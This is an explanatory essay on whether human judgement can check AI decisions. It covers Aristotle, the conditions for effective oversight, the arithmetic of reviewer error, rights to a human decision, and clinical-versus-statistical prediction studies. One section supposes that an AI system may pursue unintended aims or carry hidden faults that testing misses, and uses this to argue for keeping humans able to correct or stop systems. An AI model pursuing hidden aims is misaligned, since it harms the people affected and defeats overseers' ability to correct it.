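# Whether human wisdom and judgement can be preserved as a check on AI decision-making

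## What it means for human judgement to check a machine

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person supervises an AI system and can stop it or change its results. In hospitals, courts, insurance companies, armies and software teams, AI systems increasingly propose decisions that a person then approves or rejects. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supporters hope that people will catch the system's mistakes and handle ethical questions and unusual cases better than software does. Critics point out that developers build many AI systems to outdo human experts, who then end up supervising them, an irony that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes.

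*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that analyses computed tomography (CT) scans for bleeding inside the skull. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist looks at the scan and the tool's output, then decides what to report. Suppose the tool finds no bleed in a scan from an emergency department, but the radiologist sees a faint bright line that worries her, and she knows that the patient takes blood thinners and fell that morning.

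Her decision is consequential, meaning it seriously affects someone's life, liberty, health, livelihood or rights. She is the reviewer, the person who sees the AI system's proposed decision and may accept or reject it. If she reports a bleed, she overrides the tool. She is a check on the tool only if she can notice when its decision is wrong and stop or change it.

The machine can also be right when the reviewer disagrees with it. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article by psychologists in In-Mind, describes a radiologist who sees nothing concerning on a mammogram that a very accurate AI system has flagged as a possible cancer. If she trusts her own eyes, she may well overrule a correct finding. The difficulty for reviewers is that overruling a correct machine feels the same as overruling a mistaken one.

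### Why rules are not enough

The radiologist with the head scan is exercising judgement, which means deciding what to do in a particular case by weighing considerations that no fixed rule settles. Aristotle gave the classic account of the ability behind such judgement in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He called it *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. It is a settled ability, gained through experience, to see what matters in a situation and act well on it.

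Aristotle opens the book with a medical example. Someone who asks which medicines to take, and is told to take whatever the medical art prescribes, has heard something true but still doesn't know what to take. More informative general truths have the same weakness. Someone who knows that light meats are digestible and wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Deliberation can therefore go wrong in two places. In Aristotle's example, we may not know that all heavy water is bad, or we may not know that this water is heavy. Similarly, a radiologist may know that fresh bleeding needs urgent attention and still not see that a pale line on a scan is fresh bleeding. A further rule for recognising blood doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody must still recognise that the rule fits this scan. For Aristotle,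 this last step is a kind of perception, similar to seeing that the figure in front of us is a triangle.

Perception of this kind takes time to acquire. Aristotle observes that young people become good mathematicians but are not expected to have practical wisdom, because mathematics works by abstraction while wisdom needs familiarity with particulars. He advises paying as much attention to the undemonstrated opinions of experienced people as to proofs, "because experience has given them an eye". He also distinguishes understanding, the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about a practical matter, from practical wisdom, the ability to command what should be done. A reviewer needs both because she has to assess a proposal she did not make and then act on her assessment.

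A machine might still acquire the eye. Aristotle's argument counts against deciding by rulebook, but a modern diagnostic system learns instead from a very large number of past scans, and in that respect it resembles the man who knows about chicken. Practical wisdom also requires a concern for good ends, which is harder to ascribe to a machine. Aristotle calls the bare ability to hit whatever target one has set "cleverness", and he thinks it becomes wisdom only in someone whose aims are good. It would take a separate argument to show that this difference gives people a reason to keep the decision for themselves.

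Aristotle's wise person is also too rare for a hospital to count on having one on every shift. Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, propose a more attainable version for people who work with AI. Its main components are broad understanding, knowledge and skill, and enough awareness of one's own limits and the pitfalls of the setting to choose a sensible strategy for dealing with them. A professor who makes confident pronouncements outside his field has knowledge without this awareness, and an excellent tennis player may have skill without it. Unlike Aristotle, Karlan and Allen take no position on how much ethics the concept must contain.

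They begin with a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat of a self-driving test car, able to take over. The car had been driving well, so she had mostly been looking at her phone. The software never classified a woman crossing the road with her bicycle as a pedestrian, and the employee swerved too late to save her. The case is old as evidence about driving software, but it is more useful as evidence about supervisors, because the employee lacked a sense of when she needed to intervene.

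### Four places for a check

A hospital that adopts the CT tool has to choose where human judgement enters. People can set the rules, decide each case, review a proposal or hear an appeal.

A radiology governance committee sets the rules before any patient arrives. It may limit the tool to certain patient groups, or set the probability above which the tool raises an alarm. These rules affect every scan, though the committee doesn't look at the scans itself. Aristotle, writing about the city, gave this legislative kind of wisdom the controlling role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a text on the technology and law of managing such systems, describes people in this position as "over the loop" and notes that their oversight scales well but that they see harm to individuals late.

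A radiologist who decides each case herself reads the scan, forms a view, and treats the tool as at most one source among several. She has to attend to every patient, which takes a lot of time, and both her insights and her errors affect the decisions.

Reviewing a proposal can look almost identical, with the same doctor at the same screen, but she starts from an answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations blur the two by assuming that no automated decision has taken place as long as a human makes the final choice. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, which some scholars call quasi-automation. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely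 heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating autonomously and oversee it accordingly.

An appeal comes after a decision, when someone affected by it objects and another person reviews the case afresh, often with facts the system never had. The reviewer does not have to stay alert through hundreds of correct results. But an appeal happens only if somebody contests the decision, and a patient who goes home with an unreported bleed does not know there is anything to contest. The EDPS says oversight during operation can matter most, because a person can still step in before the result takes effect.

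Checks in these places work better in combination. Gaube and colleagues describe three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, systemic oversight has developers watch for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A radiologist who corrects one report helps one patient, but if she also reports a run of similar mistakes, the clinical lead can suspend the tool for that kind of scan and notify the vendor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering oversight according to the stakes, with a person deciding individual cases only when they are above a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

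### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person can occupy any of these places without checking the machine. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that overseers are effective at this if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues exclude pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default, though an unattractive option still counts as a real one. Ofqual's External Advisory Group lacked causal power when the British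 exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. The EDPS notes that the group could not alter how the algorithm worked in practice.

A person has epistemic access when they know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect. For the radiologist, it includes the scan, the patient's history and some idea of which kinds of bleed the tool tends to miss.

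Self-control means that the person can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Exhaustion and intoxication remove it, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. On their account, the oversight has then failed as much because of the job's design as because of the person.

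Overseers also have to want to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due. A racist who oversees an admissions system might have full power, knowledge and concentration, and use them to downgrade highly ranked applicants of colour. Ordinary conflicts of role can also weaken oversight. A personnel manager who has to invite the strongest candidates may do a poor job of protecting fairness if that would mean inviting some who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of overseers' work, concedes that design may not stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

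Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, an employer who withholds the time or information a reviewer needs cannot consistently blame her for what she missed. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash. But this finding concerns how participants felt, and people can be mistaken in feeling responsible or blameless.

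The account's weakness is its generality. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They also accept that much empirical research is needed to link particular working conditions to the four requirements. Some links are plausible without that research. A reviewer with a few seconds per case lacks epistemic access, and in extreme cases has no time to intervene. Having to write a report after every override may make her more careful, or may discourage her from overriding.

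Automation bias and rubber-stamping are different failures of review. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows that it is wrong. A reviewer may accept the recommendation instead of looking for evidence, or may notice mainly the facts that fit it, such as those that support a high risk score. Rubber-stamping is approving proposals without examining them enough to notice an error. Either can occur without the other. A radiologist can study a scan for ten minutes and still let the tool's answer sway her, and a clerk who distrusts the software may approve everything because of a quota or a long queue. Meaningful review is review by someone who has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them.

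### When review reduces errors

A reviewer who can correct a machine can also overrule it when it is right. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, psychology's term for the task of telling a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the AI system. The reviewer's detection rate, *d*, is the share of the system's wrong proposals that she overrides, and her false-override rate, *f*, is the share of its correct proposals that she overrides.

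Take a decision with two possible answers, such as bleed or no bleed, and let *e* be the share of cases that the system gets wrong. With only two answers, overriding a wrong proposal always gives the right result and overriding a correct one always gives the wrong result. The errors that remain after review come from two sources. The reviewer lets some of the system's mistakes through, a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases, and she turns some correct proposals into mistakes, a share (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

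*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This is lower than *e* only if *e·d* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*. The reviewer must correct more errors than she introduces, which means that more than half of her overrides must be right.

Suppose that she catches half of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct proposals, so that *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05. In 1,000 cases this happens:

| | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 2% of cases |
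|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors she corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Correct proposals she spoils | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 95 (9.5%) | 59 (5.9%) |

She slightly reduces the weaker system's errors but nearly triples the better system's, although she is just as skilled with both. The improvement removed most of the mistakes she could have caught and added correct answers that she could wrongly override. She starts to do net harm when the system's error rate falls below about 9.1%, which is *f* divided by (*d* + *f*). Below that point, better detection alone may not be enough to make her review beneficial. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, even a reviewer who catches every error does net harm once she overrides more than about 2% of the correct proposals.

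Telling an overseer to be more suspicious is usually bad advice. In signal detection theory, a person who needs less evidence before objecting catches more errors but also overrides more correct proposals. Suppose the system errs in 10% of cases, and the warning raises the overseer's detection rate to 80% and her false-override rate to 20%. The final error rate is then 20%. A colleague more reluctant to object, who catches only 30% of the errors but overrides only 1% of the correct proposals, reduces it to 7.9%. An overseer who is better at telling good proposals from bad can catch more errors without overriding more correct proposals. Gaube and colleagues trace this ability to whether the right cues are available and whether the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly.

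In practice, the rates would change as the system improved. According to the In-Mind article, reviewers feel a need to contribute something, and they underestimate accurate systems even when they have seen the statistics. Both habits keep the false-override rate *f* high. Sterz and colleagues describe the opposite tendency. When a system rarely fails, it is rational for reviewers to attend to other work, and a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. The detection rate *d* then falls. If a reviewer approves everything, both rates are zero and the formula gives the system's own error rate, so she provides no check.

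The formula is limited when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can replace a wrong proposal with another wrong one. It also assumes that each case has a correct answer that someone could in principle establish, which is reasonable for diagnosing a bleed but much less so for deciding a prison sentence. Finally, it leaves out the value of reviewers reporting patterns to the people who can retrain or withdraw the system.

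The condition also counts all errors alike. A missed bleed can kill, while a false alarm leads to further tests or perhaps to unnecessary treatment. If each side is weighted by harm, review is worth having when *e·d* times the harm of each error corrected exceeds (1 − *e*)·*f* times the harm of each error introduced. Suppose, for illustration, that one missed bleed is as bad as twenty false alarms, and that the same reviewer works with a system that is wrong in 2% of its proposals of either kind. Among 1,000 scans that the tool has cleared, she finds 10 missed bleeds and raises 49 false alarms. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, she prevents 200 units and causes 49, so review is well worth having even though it increases the number of errors. Among 1,000 scans on which the tool has reported a bleed, she removes 10 false alarms and dismisses 49 real bleeds, which prevents 10 units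 of harm and causes 980. A hospital with these figures should let her add a bleed on her own but ask for a second opinion before she dismisses one. The twenty-to-one ratio can't be derived from accuracy figures. The people who set the rules have to judge how many unnecessary treatments they would accept to prevent one missed bleed.

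## The arguments for keeping consequential decisions with people

The case for involving people to reduce errors weakens as machines improve, and in some fields machines already decide more accurately than people do. Many writers therefore look for reasons that would still hold if machines made fewer errors. Some argue that certain decisions need a kind of thought that machines lack. Others argue that somebody must answer for a decision, or that people owe one another decisions made by a human. A more cautious argument is that people should stay able to correct systems that nobody can yet fully verify.

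### Judgement is not calculation

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's sentences into questions. Some psychiatrists suggested that such programs might one day treat patients. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give some tasks to computers even if computers could do them. He used "deciding" to mean a computation that somebody can program, and "choosing" to mean the product of judgement.

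John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, liked to ask what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and his answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene. A judge understands other people partly from having lived a human life, and Weizenbaum believed a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, however much law it stored. He concluded that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make them wise.

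The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction between reckoning and judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A tool that reckons can analyse a scan and put a 92% probability on a bleed. Judgement, for Smith, also requires treating the scan as a picture of a real patient, caring whether the report is true of her, and taking responsibility for acting on it. He claims that current systems don't do this, but not that no machine ever could. He also worries that people impressed by reckoning will come to expect nothing more from one another.

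In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical (a formal teaching letter) of May 2026, Pope Leo XIV ties judgement to experience. He writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not mature through relationships. They adapt statistically to data, whereas a person grows through choices, mistakes and forgiveness. Aristotle also thought that practical wisdom comes with experience, but Leo puts more weight on conscience. He argues that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person, so it is wrong to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems.

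These writers all argue that some consequential decisions require judgement because they depend on considerations that calculation cannot settle. They also hold that AI systems calculate but do not judge, and conclude that people should make the decisions that require judgement.

The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) make a version of this argument that depends less on the machine's inner life. They argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantitative data and leave out qualitative information, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, if a program's estimate of a prisoner's chance of rearrest replaces a parole board's judgement of whether he has changed, the decision rests on a different question.

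However, claims about what machines lack are hard to test. Philosophers disagree about what understanding and experience are, and Weizenbaum was writing when most programs followed rules written by people. Even if Leo is right that no AI system has a conscience, good decisions may not need one. A chess program beats grandmasters without wanting to win, and a CT tool finds bleeds without caring about patients. A patient with a bleed has good reason to prefer that tool to a compassionate doctor who misses more bleeds. People also often reckon rather than judge. An official who spends two minutes applying a points table to a file isn't exercising much judgement in any of these writers' senses.

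The force of this objection depends on the decision. Whether a patient has a bleed is a matter of fact, so a hospital can check the tool's answers against it. No comparable fact settles whether ten years is too long for a robbery, or whether to keep ventilating a dying patient. A system could learn to imitate judges' past sentences, but matching them would not make those sentences just. Somebody has to judge what counts as a good answer before anyone can say that the machine gives good answers. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Susienka gives the example of a bank that builds its credit system mainly to keep out risky borrowers, and accepts that it will turn away some people who would have repaid. The resulting score reflects the bank's choice between values, but the applicant is shown only the score.

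Aziz Huq, a leading sceptic of a general right to a human decision, still concludes in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the state should not use machines for decisions that involve morally charged judgements.

The argument shows only that people must judge the aims, which a committee could do once for thousands of cases. To show that a person must decide each case, its defenders also need Aristotle's point that particular cases raise considerations nobody foresaw when writing the rules. This is plausible for sentencing and end-of-life care, but much less so for reading scans. Even with the boundary, Leo asks developers to instil values and sound judgement in AI systems as far as possible.

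### Someone must answer for the decision

Suppose a housing agency's software wrongly turns down a family. The family may want to know why, to have the decision corrected, and to receive compensation for the months they spent in a hostel. Anyone who makes a decision that seriously affects others owes them this kind of account. An AI system can print an explanation, but it cannot give this account in full, because it has no money to pay damages and nobody can sensibly punish it or accept its apology. So an identifiable person or organisation must answer for each decision the system makes or shapes.

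Unlike the argument from judgement, this one would apply even to a very wise machine if the machine could not make amends. A lack of accountability is also politically dangerous. Leo XIV writes that when an algorithm selects who is worthy of a job, a loan or a public service, and nobody is responsible for the selection, the exclusion of vulnerable people appears neutral and is therefore hard to object to. An applicant rejected because of a score may not know whom to accuse of prejudice, whereas she could accuse an official who rejected her. Leo proposes defining responsibility at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for concrete decisions, so that someone must justify each decision, monitor it and repair any harm.

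He is stricter about war, where he wants a chain of responsibility that investigators can trace through the people who design, train, authorise and use a weapon. He insists that the decision to use lethal force stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", because automated or opaque decisions to strike make it easier for everyone involved to deny responsibility for them.

An organisation can make matters worse by naming a human to answer for a system she has little power over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work alongside automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In a 2019 Council of Europe report that Susienka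 quotes, Karen Yeung applies the idea to people who supervise automated decisions. They may be reluctant to intervene, they control the system only partly, and developers and organisations can make scapegoats of them.

The death in Tempe shows how responsibility can fall on one person. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the employee in the driver's seat was charged and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have braked, so she is not a pure example of a crumple zone, but she had not designed her monotonous job.

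Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, warns that such policies can also let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm, because on paper a person was in charge. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, call the public side of this practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A supplier says there is a human in the loop, buyers and regulators feel reassured, and nobody asks what the human can see or change.

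These criticisms are reasons not to hold a person at the end of a process responsible when they have no control over it. But they depend on the idea that someone should answer for the decision, because a scapegoat is a problem only if somebody else should have answered. The better conclusion, in line with Sterz and colleagues' account, is that responsibility should fall on whoever has control. If a radiologist misses a bleed because she had eight seconds per scan, the manager who set the pace should answer for it, along with whoever bought a tool that needed closer supervision than the hospital could provide. Green proposes moving the burden in this direction by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review both.

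The case is harder when nobody had enough control or knowledge to be at fault. A well-tested system may fail in a way its makers could not reasonably have predicted. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The gap looks less serious once we separate answering for harm from deserving blame for it. An organisation can accept in advance that it will explain, correct and compensate for whatever its system does, just as the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for injuries without having been careless. The family in the hostel then still knows whom to ask and who will pay, even though nobody is guilty.

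The argument therefore requires answerable people with real control over the system. It does not require them to decide each case, though people often take it to. For example, a hospital can answer for its infusion pumps without having a nurse approve every drop.

### Recognition from someone who shares our vulnerability

Susienka sees a problem even if the machine makes no mistakes and the agency is accountable for everything. Suppose a court sends someone to prison for life because a reliable program recommended it. Human experts would have reached the same sentence, and an official reads it out. In Susienka's view, this still degrades the defendant's dignity because nobody has made the decision their own.

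She draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's 1977 distinction between appraisal respect and recognition respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements, and people can earn or lose it. Recognition respect is owed to people simply because they are persons, and it means giving that fact its proper weight when we decide how to treat them. A murderer may deserve no appraisal respect, but the judge who sentences him still owes him recognition respect.

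Susienka argues that when a decision affects the core of someone's life, that person has a claim to recognition respect. Such respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of the decision, which means appreciating what is at stake for this person, endorsing the judgement in their case, and facing its consequences. Susienka holds that an AI system cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness and the vulnerability that gives rise to compassion, and concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

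The claim is strongest where a relationship already exists. Doctors have duties to their own patients and judges to the defendants before them, and a doctor who merely passes on a program's verdict has neglected part of her role. Susienka thinks the person who delegates a decision also loses something, because people who regularly see how a law affects individuals keep asking whether it is right, and may stop if they hand those encounters to a machine. Susienka connects this with John Dewey's view that democracy depends on citizens who feel effectively responsible for their society.

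One of her arguments is weaker. She objects that statistical judgements are about people like the defendant rather than the defendant herself, and writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But a doctor who recommends an operation also reasons from what happened to earlier patients, and we would think it reckless not to. Her objection has force when a system ignores relevant facts about someone, but the problem then is missing information more than probability.

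In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make a related argument that democratic equality requires those who judge to be liable to judgement themselves. A juror could have been the defendant, and the defendant could one day sit on a jury. They argue that the thought "there but for the grace of God go I" makes a verdict an act of self-rule rather than something outsiders impose. An AI judge breaks this symmetry because it will never be put on trial, and they say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

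Role-reversibility is a stricter test than Susienka's. If engineers built a machine that understood what prison means and felt the seriousness of sending someone there, Susienka's main objection would lose much of its force, though she would still ask whether people should hand over a duty they owe one another. Role-reversibility would still exclude the machine unless it could also go to prison. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) that judges who could change places with the accused are more open to mercy, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle.

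Huq examines the case for a right to a human decision when the state uses machine learning to hand out benefits or burdens, and finds no general justification for it. (His article argues against the right, though Susienka lists him among its advocates.) He questions whether people treat us with more dignity than machines do. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may look over someone's failings in public, rank her in a few minutes and take a dislike to her. Some people would find an impersonal program less humiliating. He also suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be particular to our time, and that our children may find automated decisions ordinary.

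Huq's most careful argument concerns Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story the data scientist Cathy O'Neil told in a 2016 book. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq considers what would happen if everyone who was refused could appeal to such a person. Some would have been wrongly refused, as Taylor was, but others would have been correctly refused and would appeal anyway. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. The reviewer can't reliably tell which refusals were wrong, so she would correct some errors and create others, and each undeserved benefit may leave less for somebody who needs it. Repairing single cases may also delay repairs to the faulty records behind them.

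Huq supports this with the history of sentencing in the United States. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and in some studies racial disparities grew too. Huq concludes that adding human discretion may have done more harm than good. The evidence is suggestive, but there is no independent standard for checking whether a sentence was correct. Some of the wider spread could be justified mercy, which Huq mentions but doubts. He also accepts that disparities alone do not prove an arrangement flawed.

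Huq defends a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a right to a human decision. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 people scored at a 30% risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. Huq uses the term more broadly, for a tool that also respects due process, privacy and equality, and whose owners test it as a whole. On this view, Catherine Taylor's complaint would be that the agency judged her with a defective tool, and the remedy would be a better tool for everyone it is used on.

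In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a similar reply to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, arguing that role-reversibility matters because it serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve by other means. If the point of making judges vulnerable is to restrain cruelty, for example, a legislature whose members are themselves subject to the criminal law could limit the sentences an AI judge may pass.

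Susienka can accept much of this and still disagree. She argues that someone facing a life sentence has a claim to judgement by a person who understands what that sentence means. Error rates can't refute this, because she does not claim that human decisions are more accurate or that people enjoy them more. Huq comes close to admitting this when he says that he has no complete answer to the view that the state's moral legitimacy rests on personal participation, though he does not find that view compelling. The two sides disagree about whether judgement by an equal is valuable in itself or only for the fairness, restraint and accuracy it tends to bring.

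Those who think human decisions valuable in themselves still have to say how much accuracy they would give up for them, and who would be harmed by the loss. When the city of Flint, Michigan, abandoned an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, inspectors found such pipes at a much lower rate, which harmed the residents whose pipes they missed. Huq's remark about crowded courts also limits Susienka's argument. A clerk who barely looks up offers no more recognition than a program, so the argument supports human decisions only where the person deciding has the time and willingness to attend to the individual. Susienka herself would let people choose an AI judge, for example if human judges had treated them with bias, and she leaves it to public deliberation to settle which decisions the right to a human decision should cover. She would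 also let doctors use a program's advice, provided that they make the judgement their own before acting on it.

### Keeping the ability to correct the machine

The remaining argument is based on the limits of testing, not on any special quality of human thought. Nobody can fully verify a complex AI system before using it, so it may contain errors or pursue aims that testing has not revealed. A single hidden fault can affect every case the system handles, and some of the resulting harm may be irreversible. So until verification improves, people should stay able to notice such faults and to stop or change the system.

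Leo XIV calls current AI more "cultivated" than "built", because its developers set up a framework within which it grows rather than designing every detail. They only partly understand its internal workings. Testing helps, but it covers only the situations the testers thought of.

A system's aims are even harder to check than its errors, because it can perform very well on the wrong task. Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems can turn need into a predicted cost. A health insurer might confirm that its system predicts costs accurately and never notice that the system overlooks very sick patients whose care has cost little because they rarely see a doctor.

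A well-tested rule can also fail a particular person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule fits someone merely because it is accurate in general. Under this proposal, the care owed before applying a rule depends on how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm a mistake would do. A decision to detain someone needs a great deal of care, unlike a film recommendation, which needs almost none.

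One objection is that these arguments justify human review only if it works. A system's unreliability is no reason to have reviewers who do not notice its errors. As Wilson and colleagues report, Green found that policies for human oversight rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People's reasoning is also hard to verify. A judge may not know why she distrusts a witness, and the reasons she gives may be ones she came up with afterwards.

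In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims with a system that passed its tests. If officials review every claim, they add 100 errors on balance, because they overrule more correct decisions than wrong ones. There is also a 5% chance that the system has a hidden fault that would wrongly reject 3,000 people before anyone else found it. If the officials were certain to spot the fault at once, review would prevent 150 errors on average (5% of 3,000), which is more than the 100 it adds. If they had only an even chance of spotting it, review would prevent 75 and do net harm. Review breaks even if the officials have a two-thirds chance of spotting the fault, or a one-third chance if each wrongful rejection is twice as bad as each error they add. An auditor who examined only a sample of claims might be just as likely to find the fault, without adding the 100 errors.

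Huq prefers whole-system checks of this kind, and Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* explains why with a hypothetical exam-grading system. If most objections to the system come from wealthy parents whose children rightly received low grades, individual appeals could increase the number of wrong grades. An effective review should therefore examine how well the tool performs overall.

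The objection succeeds against relying on reviewers who cannot detect errors, but it does not refute the case for keeping people who can stop a system and do the work without it. The people who notice a fault need not be the ones who stop it. Patients, auditors or journalists may discover that a tool misses bleeds in children, but their discovery helps only if somebody can switch the tool off and the hospital still has radiologists who can read the scans without it. An organisation that can no longer do the work itself must keep running a system it knows to be faulty.

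Whether a decision can be reversed also determines when a person has to check it. If an agency wrongly refuses a benefit, it can restore the payments later, although the claimant will still have gone months without them. Nobody can reverse a missile strike or the death of a patient whose bleed was missed. In those cases a correction has to come before the decision takes effect, which is a reason to slow the decision down and spend more on making its reviewers effective, but not to add an ineffective reviewer.

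This argument is the most practical of the four and the least permanent. It would weaken if engineers learned to check a system's aims and errors thoroughly, while the argument from role-reversibility would not.

### Matching the arguments to the places for a check

The argument from judgement is strongest for having people set the rules, since they choose what the system aims at. It supports having a person decide each case only where the cases raise moral questions that the rules leave open, as in sentencing. Huq points out that the law often allows officials to consider only a closed list of facts. If a benefit depends only on age and income, a reviewer cannot take anything else about the applicant into account, however moving it is. Whether the rule should be that strict is a matter of judgement, and the legislature should decide it.

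Accountability requires little human involvement in routine cases. The organisation that adopts a system can answer for it if the people affected can get an explanation and a remedy. An appeal is the natural place to demand both. Adding a reviewer who lacks power or information does not improve accountability.

The argument from recognition most strongly supports having a person decide every case, because a rule-making committee never meets the people its rules affect. Susienka thinks a reviewer can provide recognition by considering the affected person and taking the decision as their own, but doubts that many reviewers would, given the psychological and institutional pressure to agree with the machine. An appeal offers recognition late, and only to those who ask for it. Appeals are better suited to mercy, since an official can reduce a penalty after a machine has correctly classified the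 case.

The stage at which people need to be able to correct a decision depends on the harm it could do. If officials can undo a mistake, appeals and regular audits may be enough, though the people in charge of the system must also be able to withdraw it. If the mistake cannot be undone, someone has to review the decision before it takes effect. For the CT tool, a radiologist must check the scan before the patient goes home, and her review is justified only if she finds enough of the bleeds that the tool misses.

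## Comparisons of human and machine accuracy

Whether people judge accurately enough to correct a machine is partly an empirical question, which researchers began to study long before modern AI. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 people released on parole. For each person, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the crime, the length of the sentence and the person's age, were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions, and Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the results for two of them. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Burgess's count, but their predictions of failure were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also leave difficult cases undecided, while the count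 gave an answer for everyone.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing clinical and statistical prediction in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert reaches a conclusion by thinking about the evidence, perhaps with colleagues. In statistical prediction, an equation, a table or a simple count combines the evidence, so the same facts always give the same answer. The statistical method equalled or beat the experts in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

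William Grove later led a much larger meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), published in full in 2000. He and his colleagues found 136 studies that compared experts with a formula on questions of health or human behaviour, including diagnosis, success in training and parole violation. They counted one method as more accurate only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in 8, while the two were about equally accurate in the other 64.

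In most studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and they never had less. Their years of experience made little or no difference to how well they did against the formula. Grove had hoped to identify fields in which experts did better, but the eight studies in which they outperformed the formula had nothing obvious in common.

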